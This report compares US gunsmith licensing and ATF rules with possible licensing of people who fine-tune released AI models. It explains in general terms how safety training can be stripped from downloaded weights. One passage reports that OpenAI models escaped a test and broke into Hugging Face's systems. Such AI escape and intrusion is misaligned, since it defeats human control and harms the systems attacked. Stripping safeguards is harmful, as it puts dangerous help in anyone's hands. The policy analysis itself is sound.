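# US gunsmith licensing as a model for regulating people who fine-tune released AI models

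## Background on released AI models and US gun licensing

In the United States, a gunsmith, someone who repairs or customises guns for a living, needs a federal licence. Some alterations, such as cutting a rifle's barrel to less than 16 inches, also need government approval beforehand, and a few are illegal for almost everyone. Several companies publish AI models that anyone can download, and users retrain them for their own purposes. Some users retrain them to stop refusing dangerous requests, and no federal licence covers that work. Should a person who strips the safety training from a released model have duties like a gunsmith's?

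### Weights, fine-tuning and safety training

An AI language model consists mostly of billions of stored numbers called *weights*. A program converts text into numbers, combines them with the weights by multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word fragment that might come next. During training, a program works through an enormous quantity of writing, repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the real text and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody sets a weight by hand, and a given fact or habit usually isn't stored in a single weight.

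All this costs a great deal of money and produces the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, treats the weights as the component that matters most for regulation, because whoever holds them can adapt the model extensively without repeating the original training.

An *open-weight model*, or released model, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Most developers withhold the training data and other details, so calling these models open-source, as many people do, overstates what the public gets. Users can run and customise the model but, as Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* explains, cannot fully inspect or reproduce it. The weights are enough for someone who wants to change how a model behaves. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and customers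 send it requests over the internet.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, by much the same procedure as the original training but usually on far less data. Most fine-tuning is mundane. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the information company Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba, to fit its own standards of safety, accuracy and neutrality, and the coding firm Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One analyst told Fortune (2026) that cost and ease of fine-tuning lead companies to adopt Chinese models, since many find it easier to adapt downloaded weights than to pay top prices for a closed model they do not need.

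*Safety training* teaches a model to refuse or avoid harmful requests. Developers show the model examples of good responses, or reward the responses they prefer, until it reliably refuses requests such as those for help with a weapon. This changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so a modifier who trains the model further can shift them back. Closed models usually also sit behind filters on the developer's servers, but a person who downloads a model's weights can run them without filters. A *safety-removed model* is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The definition specifies intent because Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, apparently harmless fine-tuning.

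Safety removal used to take time and deep expertise. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that it had become far more accessible and popular by May 2026. A safety-removed model rarely stays with the person who made it. A *host* is a service that stores models and lets others download them. The best known is Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. The *original developer* uploads a model there, and a *modifier* downloads it, changes it and uploads the result under a new name. The next modifier can start from that version.

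### Why a developer cannot recall released weights

A developer that does not release its model's weights can monitor how people use the model, close accounts or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

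A developer cannot switch off a model after releasing it. The weights are a set of files, and every download creates a complete copy that runs without any contact with the developer. The developer can delete its own page, ask hosts to take down other copies, and publish a corrected version. None of these steps changes the copies already on other people's machines, and anyone who has a copy can upload it again.

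Developers attach legal conditions to their releases, but these are hard to enforce. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used the models for Chinese military purposes.

Both sides of the policy argument agree that released models are hard to control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. The most prominent defence of open weights is Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face also signed. It concedes that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The letter still opposes prohibition,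 arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

If the original developer cannot control what happens to a model after release, a regulator who still wants to act has to focus on the modifier, the host or the final user. This is why the gunsmith comparison is attractive. The main practical difficulty, identified by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is that oversight of open models depends heavily on users being transparent about how they use them, and malicious users will not be.

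### The gun statutes and ATF

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, a few months after the murders of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert F. Kennedy. It is the main federal statute on ordinary rifles, shotguns and handguns. Anyone "engaged in the business" of making, importing or dealing in guns, which means doing so regularly for profit, must hold a *federal firearms licence*. Licence holders must keep records of the guns they handle. Manufacturers and importers must put a serial number on the *frame or receiver*, the part that the law treats as the gun itself. The Act also bars some people, including most of those with felony convictions, from possessing guns. It treats gunsmiths as a kind of dealer.

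Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934 in response to gang violence. The Act covers only a short list of weapons, including machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and silencers, which it regulates through tax and registration. A private person who wants to make one of these weapons must apply first, and the government enters the weapon in a central register. In 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero for most of the list, though not for machine guns, and left registration in place. Because the Act applies based on the type of weapon, it covers people who have never sold or repaired a gun for money. For example, an owner who saws down the barrel of a hunting rifle at home may have made a weapon that the Act covers.

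The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department, administers both statutes. It issues the licences, inspects the businesses that hold them, keeps the register of National Firearms Act weapons, and uses licence holders' records to trace guns from crime scenes. It also publishes rulings on how the statutes apply to particular parts and kinds of work. AI has no equivalent agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluates models, including open-weight ones, but does not issue licences.

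Whether someone needs a US gunsmithing licence depends on whether they work on guns as a business and who owns the guns, not on whether they repair or modify them. A shop that only repairs customers' guns needs a licence, as does one that customises them, but a hobbyist who fits a new stock to his or her own rifle does not. Separate provisions, chiefly in the National Firearms Act, deal with changes in what a gun can do.

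A proposal to license fine-tuners the way the law licenses gunsmiths could mean either of two rules. The first would cover anyone who alters models for customers as a business, however harmless the work. It would apply to a consultancy that tunes Qwen to handle hotel bookings, but not to a hobbyist who removes the safety training from a powerful model and gives the result away. The second, modeled on the National Firearms Act, would cover the hobbyist but not the consultancy, because it would apply to particular results, such as a capable model that no longer refuses requests, regardless of who produced them or whether money changed hands.

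Nobody appears to have published a comparison between fine-tuners and gunsmiths. The closest work is on related questions. Özcan and colleagues discuss how much evidence of safety a developer should have before releasing weights, Khawam examines where export controls can still work, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. This report therefore has to build the comparison from the gun statutes and from existing proposals that address people who modify models.

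### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

The risk from a model whose safeguards have been removed depends on what it can do, and the best released models are now close behind the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The lag in other fields may differ. The estimate may also already be out of date, because the institute examined Chinese models from mid-April, and Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, judged Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, to be a significant advance on them.

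In November, after a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. An American developer had rated it at about the level of Mythos Preview, a model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Five months is within the British institute's range, so the finding supports that estimate more than it contradicts it. The change is in what a model five months behind the frontier can do. The committees also estimate that stripping Zhipu's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

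In 2025 the US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who feared stifling innovation blocked both ideas. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and more than 100 other firms to the list in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

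Kimi K3 revived the argument in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covertly training on the outputs of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. The options under discussion included barring US cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites New York Times reporting. Much of the American industry objected, and the administration turned instead to making American models more competitive. OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's letter within days. Anthropic did not, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban. He asked for safety tests on all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, according to SiliconANGLE's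 *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

A blacklist might not have achieved much. Zhipu is already on the Entity List. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. According to Uren, the company then downloaded Zhipu's GLM 5.2, ran it on its own hardware and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. The episode also shows that people with good reasons sometimes need a model that will handle dangerous material.

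China's proposed export controls have the same limit. In October its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, but the draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

As of 20 November 2026, US officials had not imposed new restrictions on Chinese AI companies. AsiaOne reported that day that the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The congressional report, published the same day, makes 12 recommendations. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. Such a record would provide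 a little of the traceability that serial numbers and dealers' records provide for guns, at least among companies that keep it honestly.

These measures depend mostly on where a model comes from and which companies use or host it. US companies also release open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron. A person in Ohio who removed the safety training from one of those and posted the result online would fall outside both the disclosure plan and the proposed ban on Chinese models in federal work.

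## Which work on guns needs a licence

A shop that repairs or customises its customers' guns for money needs a federal dealer's licence. If it makes or rebuilds guns of its own to sell, it usually needs a federal manufacturer's licence instead, which carries heavier duties.

### The statutory definitions

Under section 921(a)(11) of Title 18 of the US Code, the term *dealer* covers both people who sell guns and gunsmiths, whose business is to repair guns or to make or fit "special barrels, stocks, or trigger mechanisms". Repair and customising require the same licence, so a shop that replaces broken firing pins fills in the same application as one that builds target triggers. ATF calls this a type 01 licence, and ordinary gun shops hold it too. ATF's proposed rule *Revising Regulations Defining "Engaged in the Business" as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026) reports 46,072 holders in fiscal year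 2025, down from 52,993 in 2021.

Paragraph 10 defines a *manufacturer* as anyone in the business of making guns or ammunition "for purposes of sale or distribution". The gunsmith clause doesn't include that phrase, and most of the rulings on gunsmiths depend on this difference.

Paragraph 21 defines *engaged in the business* separately for each trade. A manufacturer devotes "time, attention, and labor" to making guns as a regular trade, mainly to earn a livelihood and profit by selling or distributing them. The test for a gunsmith is nearly the same, except that the money can come from the work itself. ATF's current regulations exclude a person who only "occasionally repairs or customizes firearms", such as a machinist who helps a cousin once a year. They include people who work part-time or from home, so a machinist who fits triggers in a garage every weekend for paying customers probably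 needs a licence.

No set number of jobs turns occasional work into a business. In its 2026 proposal, ATF described the equivalent test for people who buy and resell guns as a standard, not a rule. Someone who sells two guns can be in business if he intends to keep trading for profit, while someone who sells 50 from a personal collection may not be. Gunsmiths face similar uncertainty. In 2022, Congress broadened the test for resellers, who now count as being in business if they aim mainly at profit, even if they don't seek a livelihood. The definitions for gunsmiths and manufacturers still mention both livelihood and profit.

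### Why ownership and resale matter

The oldest relevant ruling, Revenue Ruling 55-342, dates from 1955, when the Internal Revenue Service enforced an earlier gun statute. It let a licensed dealer assemble guns from parts one at a time, but required a manufacturer's licence to assemble them in quantity for sale. According to Ficaretta and Reeves, in *ATF Publishes Ruling 2015-1 with New Rules*, ATF relied on this ruling for decades to let gunsmiths build guns to a customer's order, even when the gunsmith supplied some of the materials. Both are firearms lawyers, and Ficaretta was legal counsel to ATF for 26 years.

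In 2009 ATF stopped treating two kinds of work as manufacturing. Ruling 2009-1 covers cosmetic work, such as engraving a gun or painting it in camouflage. Ruling 2009-2 covers "drop-in" replacement parts, which a gunsmith can install in a fully assembled gun without altering it. A business that does no other work on guns needs only a dealer's licence.

ATF considers a good deal of ordinary gunsmithing to be manufacturing. This includes installing parts on a frame or receiver if the gun is for sale, and applying a coating that mainly makes the gun more durable. Gun makers had begun sending guns to specialists for plating, anodising and heat treatment. They wanted to know whether licensed gunsmiths, who do not have to put serial numbers on guns or keep production records, could do this work.

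ATF (2010) held in Ruling 2010-10 that gunsmiths could coat guns and install parts for gun companies without a manufacturer's licence. The agency accepted that these are manufacturing activities, but the statute requires the licence only of a person in the *business* of manufacturing, and a person is in that business only if the income comes from selling or distributing the guns. A gunsmith who works on a customer's gun, returns it and charges for labour and parts has not sold a gun. ATF saw no reason to treat the gunsmith differently when the customer is a gun company.

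The ruling sets three conditions for this contract work:

1. The gunsmith must not own the guns, even in part.
2. The gunsmith must return them to the importer or manufacturer, and must not sell or distribute them to anyone outside the manufacturing process.
3. The importer or manufacturer must already have marked them with serial numbers and the other details that federal law requires.

The third condition is meant to keep guns traceable. Gunsmiths do not have to mark guns, so an unmarked gun stolen from the workshop would be untraceable.

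If the gunsmith buys the guns, does the same work on them and sells them for profit, ATF treats this as the gunsmith's own manufacturing business, even though the guns may be no more dangerous than before. The gunsmith must then get a manufacturer's licence, mark every gun, keep permanent production records, file annual reports and pay any manufacturer's tax. The gunsmith must also keep guns made for sale apart from guns that customers have left for service.

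An inspector cannot tell from a freshly coated rifle which licence the shop needed, so ATF relies on paperwork. It suggests that a shop keep the contract, the customer's instructions, the invoices and a copy of the other party's licence, and record gunsmithing jobs separately from its other dealing. If a shop lacks these records, ATF may presume that the shop is manufacturing for itself without the right licence.

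Ruling 2010-10 interprets only the Gun Control Act. It does not apply to anyone who makes weapons covered by the National Firearms Act, so a gunsmith who shortens a rifle barrel below the legal limit cannot rely on it, whoever owns the rifle.

### When finishing a part creates a gun

When the work creates a new gun, ownership no longer decides whether the work needs a licence. Some companies sell *blanks*, also called 80% receivers, which are castings or machined bodies too unfinished to count as receivers. The Gun Control Act did not treat a blank as a gun, so people could buy one with no serial number. Some buyers then wanted a machine shop or a gunsmith to finish the blank.

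In Ruling 2015-1, ATF (2015) held that a business that makes a receiver from a blank needs a manufacturer's licence, even if the customer owns the blank and every other part. So does a business that makes an unfinished receiver usable in a working gun. ATF relied partly on *Broughman v. Carver* (2010), in which a federal appeals court read "manufacture" in its ordinary sense of making a product suitable for use.

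It was harder to show that the shop "distributes" a gun by handing the customer's own property back. ATF reasoned that a customer who has a gun repaired gets the same gun back, whereas a customer who has a blank machined brings in a piece of metal and leaves with a firearm. ATF also argued that allowing gunsmiths to do this under a dealer's licence would undermine the Act's purpose, because people could obtain complete guns with no serial number or production record, and police could not trace them.

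ATF then closed a loophole in the ruling. Some shops charged customers a fee to operate a computer-controlled milling machine themselves, so that the customer would count as the maker. ATF held that a business that controls access to the machine is the manufacturer, even if the customer operates it. The obvious counterpart in AI would be a company that rents out computers for fine-tuning, though a machine shop can more easily see what its customers are making.

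Ficaretta and Reeves object that ATF reversed more than 50 years of its own practice without asking for public comment. They note that Ruling 2010-10 had allowed work on "firearms (frames, receivers, or otherwise)", which the industry reasonably took to include machining. They also expected the cost to close some businesses, since a licensed manufacturer also had to register with the State Department, for at least $2,250 a year at the time. The complaint about procedure seems fair, and the reading of "distribution" is strained. ATF's worry about tracing is also real, and the two lawyers concede it may be valid.

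After the change, fitting barrels and stocks to customers' finished frames and returning the guns for the customers' personal use still counted as gunsmithing. Under the ruling, drilling a receiver to mount a telescopic sight does not count as machining.

### Where the word "repair" matters

When a licence holder transfers a gun to an unlicensed person, the recipient normally has to fill in a federal form, Form 4473, and pass a background check. ATF's *§ 478.124 Firearms transaction record* does not require the form when a customer left the gun solely for "repair or customizing" and the gunsmith returns it, or a replacement, to the same person. The background check is also unnecessary in that case. The exception treats customising and repair alike, so a rifle returned with a new barrel and trigger is treated the same as one returned with a new spring. ATF's *§ 478.147 Return of firearm* also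 allows the gunsmith to ship the gun back across state lines.

The exception does not apply when someone else collects the gun for the owner. NSSF's *ATF Q&A* (2017), from the gun industry's trade association, gives the example of a customer who cannot pick up a repaired gun before a hunting trip and sends an adult relative. The relative must complete the form and pass a background check. A gunsmith also may not return a gun to its owner if he knows, or has good reason to believe, that the law bars the owner from having one.

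ATF applies the same approach to home-made guns. If the owner of an unmarked home-made gun asks a gunsmith to engrave a serial number on it, ATF classes the engraving as customising, and the gunsmith can return the gun to the owner without a background check. If the gun goes to anyone else, the gunsmith must mark and record it, get a completed form from the recipient and run a background check.

The difference between repair and modification decides which licence a shop needs only when the gun is for sale. A rule that took effect in August 2022 amended ATF's definition of a gunsmith, which now mainly covers services on existing guns that are not for sale. For guns that are for sale, the definition still covers repairs to complete weapons, such as replacing worn or broken parts. It does not cover making guns by completing, assembling or coating them, which needs a manufacturer's licence. A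 dealer can therefore fix a used rifle's broken extractor and offer the rifle for sale, but a dealer who rebuilds the rifle for sale probably needs a manufacturer's licence.

This wording seems to conflict with Ruling 2010-10, because a gunsmith who coats new guns for a manufacturer is working on guns that somebody will sell. The most likely way to reconcile them is to read the definition as excluding only work that needs a manufacturer's licence, which contract work under the ruling does not. A gunsmith who depends on such contracts would still want ATF to confirm this reading in writing.

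### What the 2026 rule package changes

On 29 April 2026 ATF released a large package of proposed and final rules. *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, summarises most of the package and lists no rule that changes the distinction between gunsmiths and manufacturers.

The proposal that comes closest would rewrite "engaged in the business" for people who buy and resell guns. In 2024 ATF added presumptions to that definition, such as that a person who repeatedly resold guns within 30 days of buying them was in business. Federal judges in Texas and Alabama found that the 2024 rule conflicted with the statute or went beyond it, and ATF now agrees that it had serious problems. But ATF's proposed replacement covers only dealers "other than a gunsmith or a pawnbroker", and it does not change the paragraphs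 on gunsmiths and manufacturers.

Even that change was not final in the autumn. *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision* (Knighton, 2026) quotes ATF's director, Robert Cekada, as saying the agency was still reviewing public comments. ATF was also appealing a court decision against the 2024 rule. Cekada wants to drop the presumptions but keep some other provisions, including the definitions of "purchase" and "sale".

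A separate ATF proposal, *Revising Firearms Transaction Record, "Form 4473"* (2026), would revise the form that buyers fill in. It would reword the exception for returned guns but keep it for both repair and customising. It would also replace five older rulings and procedures on identification, forms and record-keeping for transfers, but none of the gunsmith rulings.

### Six cases

The table shows how the rules apply to six jobs. In each case the gun is an ordinary rifle, and "shop" means a business that does this kind of work regularly for profit.

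| Work | Licence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shop replaces a worn part in a customer's rifle with an identical one | Dealer's | Repairing guns as a business is gunsmithing |
| A shop paints a customer's rifle in camouflage | Dealer's | Cosmetic work is not manufacturing, but ATF requires a dealer's licence for doing it as a business |
| A shop fits a custom trigger to a customer's rifle | Dealer's | The definition of a dealer names this work |
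| A shop buys ten rifles, fits new barrels and stocks, coats them and sells them | Manufacturer's | The shop owns the rifles and profits by selling them |
| A shop machines a customer's blank into a working receiver | Manufacturer's | The work creates a gun, and ATF counts handing it over as distribution |
| An owner fits a new stock and trigger to his or her own rifle at home | None | The owner is not in business |

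If ten customers had each brought in a rifle and ordered the same barrel, stock and coating, the shop would have needed only a dealer's licence, even though the finished rifles would have been identical. The number ten has no legal significance. A dealer's licence would also have been enough if the shop had bought the rifles and only repaired them before selling them. Someone who did no work on the guns could still need a dealer's licence. ATF gives the example of a person who buys ten handguns to resell at a profit and starts selling them at a flea market three days later.

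Replacing the worn part needs a dealer's licence whether the rifle belongs to a customer or to the shop. It is less clear which licence the shop needs to paint its own stock before selling it. Ruling 2009-1 suggests that camouflage is only decoration, but the current definition of a gunsmith lists "applying coatings" to guns for sale as work for a manufacturer, and does not separate decorative coatings from protective ones. Even before that definition existed, Ficaretta and Reeves wrote that minor treatments such as bluing and powder-coating require a manufacturer's licence when the gun is for sale.

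A dealer's licence is enough for fitting the custom trigger only if the rifle still fires one shot for each pull. A trigger that made the rifle fire automatically would turn it into a machine gun.

The Gun Control Act does not prohibit an unlicensed person from making an entire gun for personal use, as Ficaretta and Reeves explain. An owner could buy a blank and finish it with their own tools, although a shop would need a manufacturer's licence to do the same job. Only licence holders have a federal duty to put serial numbers on guns, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The National Firearms Act still covers owners who make a short-barrelled rifle or a silencer. However, Williams (2026) reports in *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles* that the department said in October 2026 it would stop broadly enforcing registration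 of those weapons.

Owners can also sell or give away a gun without becoming manufacturers or dealers. One isolated sale does not make a business, though a pattern of buying, altering and reselling guns for profit does. Giving altered guns away is distribution in the ordinary sense of the word, but a person who earns nothing from it is not a manufacturer, because the definition requires livelihood and profit to be the main objective. ATF's proposed text makes an exception for people who regularly buy guns and pass them on for criminal purposes or terrorism, in which case the government does not have to prove a profit motive.

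Whether work on a gun needs a licence therefore depends on whether it is done as a business, who owns the gun and whether it will be sold, though unfinished receivers are treated differently. The worker's skill and the extent of the alteration matter little. A hobbyist can completely rebuild a rifle at home without a licence, but a shop that charges customers to replace worn springs needs one.

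## What a gunsmith's licence requires and how it is enforced

A machinist who wants to repair customers' guns for a living must apply to ATF for a dealer's licence, pay $200 and wait for an inspector to visit. The Gun Control Act sets rules for who may hold the licence and what records they must keep, but it doesn't require a test of whether they can fix a gun. Customers and the courts judge the quality of the work.

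### Getting the licence

An applicant must be at least 21 and legally allowed to have guns. The business needs fixed premises, which can be a house if local zoning rules permit it. The applicant certifies that the business will comply with state and local law, notifies the local police chief, and sends fingerprints and a photograph to ATF. ATF can refuse an applicant who has wilfully violated the Act or lied on the form. It has 60 days to decide and must grant the licence if the applicant meets the conditions.

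A gunsmith's licence lasts three years and costs $90 to renew. A manufacturer's licence carries heavier duties but initially costs less, at $150 for three years.

ATF's *Fact Sheet* for fiscal year 2025 reports 8,562 inspections of applicants. ATF approved 6,347 of the applicants and refused 14. The other 2,201 withdrew or abandoned their applications, some of them perhaps after an inspector pointed out a problem.

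### Records, thefts, traces and inspections

The gunsmith's main continuing duty is to record guns received and returned. By the end of the next business day after a gun arrives, the shop must write down the gun's maker, model, serial number, type and calibre, and the name and address of the person who brought it in. The shop must record the gun's return within seven days. ATF does not require an entry if the customer gets the gun back the same day.

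A shop that discovers a gun missing has 48 hours to tell both ATF and the local police. It must also respond within 24 hours when ATF asks about a gun it is tracing. To trace a gun found at a crime scene, police send ATF its serial number. ATF asks the manufacturer who bought the gun, then asks that wholesaler or shop, and so on until it reaches the first retail buyer. Federal law bars ATF from building a central register of ordinary gun owners, so it depends on each business's records. ATF received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal year 2025.

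Gunsmiths are mostly outside this chain. A gunsmith who refinished a rifle ten years after its first sale has a record of who owned it at the time of the work, but ATF would not find that gunsmith through the manufacturer's and retailer's records.

ATF may inspect a licence holder's records and stock once in any 12 months without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing. It can also inspect them at other times to trace a particular gun or pursue a criminal investigation. The Supreme Court approved warrantless inspections of gun dealers in *United States v. Biswell* (1972), partly because people who enter such a closely regulated trade know that inspectors will come.

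A manufacturer has the same duties on thefts, traces and inspections, and several more:

| Duty | Gunsmith with a dealer's licence | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Guns received and returned | Guns made, acquired and sold |
| Serial numbers | Only on unmarked home-made guns taken into stock or kept for work | On every gun made |
| Annual production report to ATF | No | Yes |
| Federal excise tax | No | 10% of the price of handguns and 11% of other guns, for makers of 50 or more a year |

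### Marking privately made guns

A *privately made firearm* is one made by an unlicensed person that has no serial number from a licensed business. ATF counted about 45,000 suspected privately made firearms that police recovered between 2016 and 2021. In 2022 it issued a rule meant to bring these guns into the tracing system when they reached a licensed business.

A gunsmith or other licence holder who takes in an unmarked gun must engrave a serial number on it within seven days, or before the gun leaves if that is sooner. The number begins with digits from the business's licence, so police who later find the gun know which shop to ask. A gunsmith who repairs the gun and returns it to the same customer that day need not mark it, so an owner can have an unmarked gun serviced for years if each repair is finished the same day.

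The rule created demand for engraving, and ATF did not want every engraver to need a manufacturer's licence. It therefore widened the definition of a gunsmith to include, in ATF's summary, people who mark privately made guns as a regular business for livelihood and profit. A jeweller with an engraving machine could now get a dealer's licence for this work alone. Gunsmiths must do the engraving at their own licensed premises, not at a customer's shop, even if the customer also holds a licence.

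The marking duty appears to remain in force, though the rule containing it is being challenged in court. In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the rule's treatment of unfinished guns violated the Second Amendment and was too vague to give fair notice. His injunction protects the company Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's members, and only for certain Defense Distributed products, according to The Hayride's *Judge sides with Defense Distributed over gun 'frame or receiver' rules* (2026). NRA-ILA's *Biden-Era “Engaged in the Business” Rule (Again) Ruled Illegal* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, describes the rule as invalid, which suggests a much broader injunction. Everytown Law, which supports gun control, called the decision "egregiously wrong" and expected the Justice Department to appeal.

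ATF may change the rule itself. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated in May 2026, says of the rule that legal reviews of "more technically challenging" rules were continuing. ATF has already proposed changing another part of the rule so that licence holders would keep their records for 20 or 30 years instead of indefinitely, according to *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*.

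### How often ATF inspects

At the end of fiscal year 2025 there were 127,739 federal firearms licences:

| Type of licence | Number |
|---|---|
| Collectors | 49,984 |
| Dealers, including gunsmiths | 46,072 |
| Manufacturers of guns | 21,367 |
| Pawnbrokers | 5,929 |
| Manufacturers of ammunition | 1,748 |
| Importers | 1,678 |
| Dealers, makers and importers of destructive devices such as grenades | 961 |

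Excluding collectors, who hold a special licence for buying historic guns and are not in business, leaves 77,755 licences. ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections that year. At that rate, an inspector would visit the average business about once every nine years (77,755 ÷ 8,472 = 9.2), or once in three licence terms. The real interval varies because ATF does not pick businesses at random. ATF's figures combine gunsmiths with gun shops, so the interval for gunsmiths alone cannot be calculated.

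ATF inspects explosives businesses far more often than gun businesses. It made 3,304 compliance inspections among 8,955 explosives licence and permit holders, or about one per holder every 2.7 years. Federal law generally requires ATF to check explosives storage at least every three years. The Gun Control Act sets no such minimum for gun businesses.

Staffing explains part of the gap. ATF had 722 inspectors in fiscal year 2025, down from 857 the year before, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2025). Inspectors also have to visit applicants, and they made slightly more of those visits than compliance inspections of existing gun businesses. A new gunsmith is therefore very likely to meet an inspector before opening but may not meet another for a decade.

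### Violations and revocations

In fiscal year 2025, 4,604 compliance inspections, more than half of the total, found no violations. Inspectors recommended only a report of violations in 1,553 cases, a warning letter in 677 and a warning conference in 547. Another 881 inspections ended with the business surrendering its licence or closing. Inspectors recommended revocation in 83 cases, about 1% of the total.

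The ten most common violations all concerned records, forms or reports. Inspectors cited 40,763 failures to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns received and disposed of, and 23,415 failures to obtain a completed buyer's form. One badly run shop can account for hundreds of these. Some are trivial, such as a missing date, but a missing entry for a gun can stop investigators from tracing it.

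ATF can revoke a licence only for a wilful violation, and the holder can demand a hearing and then take the case to federal court. In 2026, ATF proposed defining "willfully" for this purpose as knowing that the conduct is unlawful, even without knowing which provision forbids it, so an honest mistake would not count. NSSF's training slides, *14 Ways You Can Get Your FFL Revoked in 2026*, list wilful violations that can lead an inspector to recommend revocation.

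The number of licences ATF revokes has depended heavily on who runs the government. In 2021 the Biden administration adopted a "zero tolerance" policy for five serious kinds of wilful violation, including selling a gun without a background check. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers guns, found that ATF revoked three times as many licences in fiscal year 2022 as in the year before, while inspecting a similar number of shops. ATF revoked 157 licences in 2023 and 195 in 2024, according to Buckeye Firearms Association's *ATF 'zero tolerance' report shows imperative of Trump decision to deep-six policy*. The association, a gun-rights group, objects that ATF was punishing paperwork errors that endangered no one.

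The Trump administration ended the policy in April 2025, halfway through the fiscal year. Recommended revocations fell to 83 that year. ATF now gives less weight to "immaterial paperwork errors" and more to whether guns can be traced. Businesses that lost or surrendered their licences under the old policy can also reapply. Smoking Gun, a site run by the gun-control group Everytown, cites ProPublica's reporting that those who might benefit include an Arizona dealer found by a federal judge to have repeatedly disregarded the regulations.

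The 83 are inspectors' recommendations, and the same fact sheet separately lists eight completed revocation assignments, six of which ended in revocation. The earlier totals may also be recommendations. These figures are therefore not an exact count of licences lost.

### The 2024 dealer rule

Inspections cover only licence holders. In 2024 ATF tried to get more unlicensed gun sellers to obtain licences, through a rule that set presumptions about who is "engaged in the business" of buying and reselling guns. The presumptions did not cover gunsmiths. Besides quick resales, the rule treated some conduct as evidence of an intent to profit, such as setting up a business account to take card payments for repeated gun sales. ATF expected more people to get licences, which would lead to more background checks and more records for tracing guns.

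Two years later ATF proposed to repeal most of the rule because these effects had not appeared. ATF reported that applications for dealers' licences had fallen from 4,544 in fiscal year 2023 to 4,350 in 2024 and 4,160 in 2025. It also informally surveyed its field offices and found no civil case in which anyone had cited the presumptions, and it knew of no criminal case either.

The application figures are weak evidence that the rule failed. Applications had been falling since 2021, when there were 7,445, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the rule. The rule took effect in May 2024, and within a month a judge had blocked ATF from enforcing it against Texas, three other states and several gun-rights groups. Some sellers may also have stopped selling rather than apply for a licence. In its proposal, ATF acknowledges that people who stopped because of the rule might start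 again without a licence once it is gone, but it considers the added risk to public safety minimal.

ATF's legal argument is stronger, because the statute defines who needs a licence and a presumption could force sellers to prove their innocence. Two of the plaintiffs in the Alabama case told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025) that fear of prosecution had stopped them trading guns with acquaintances and at local shows. ATF says repealing the rule will not affect trafficking prosecutions, because the statute itself makes it a crime to deal without a licence.

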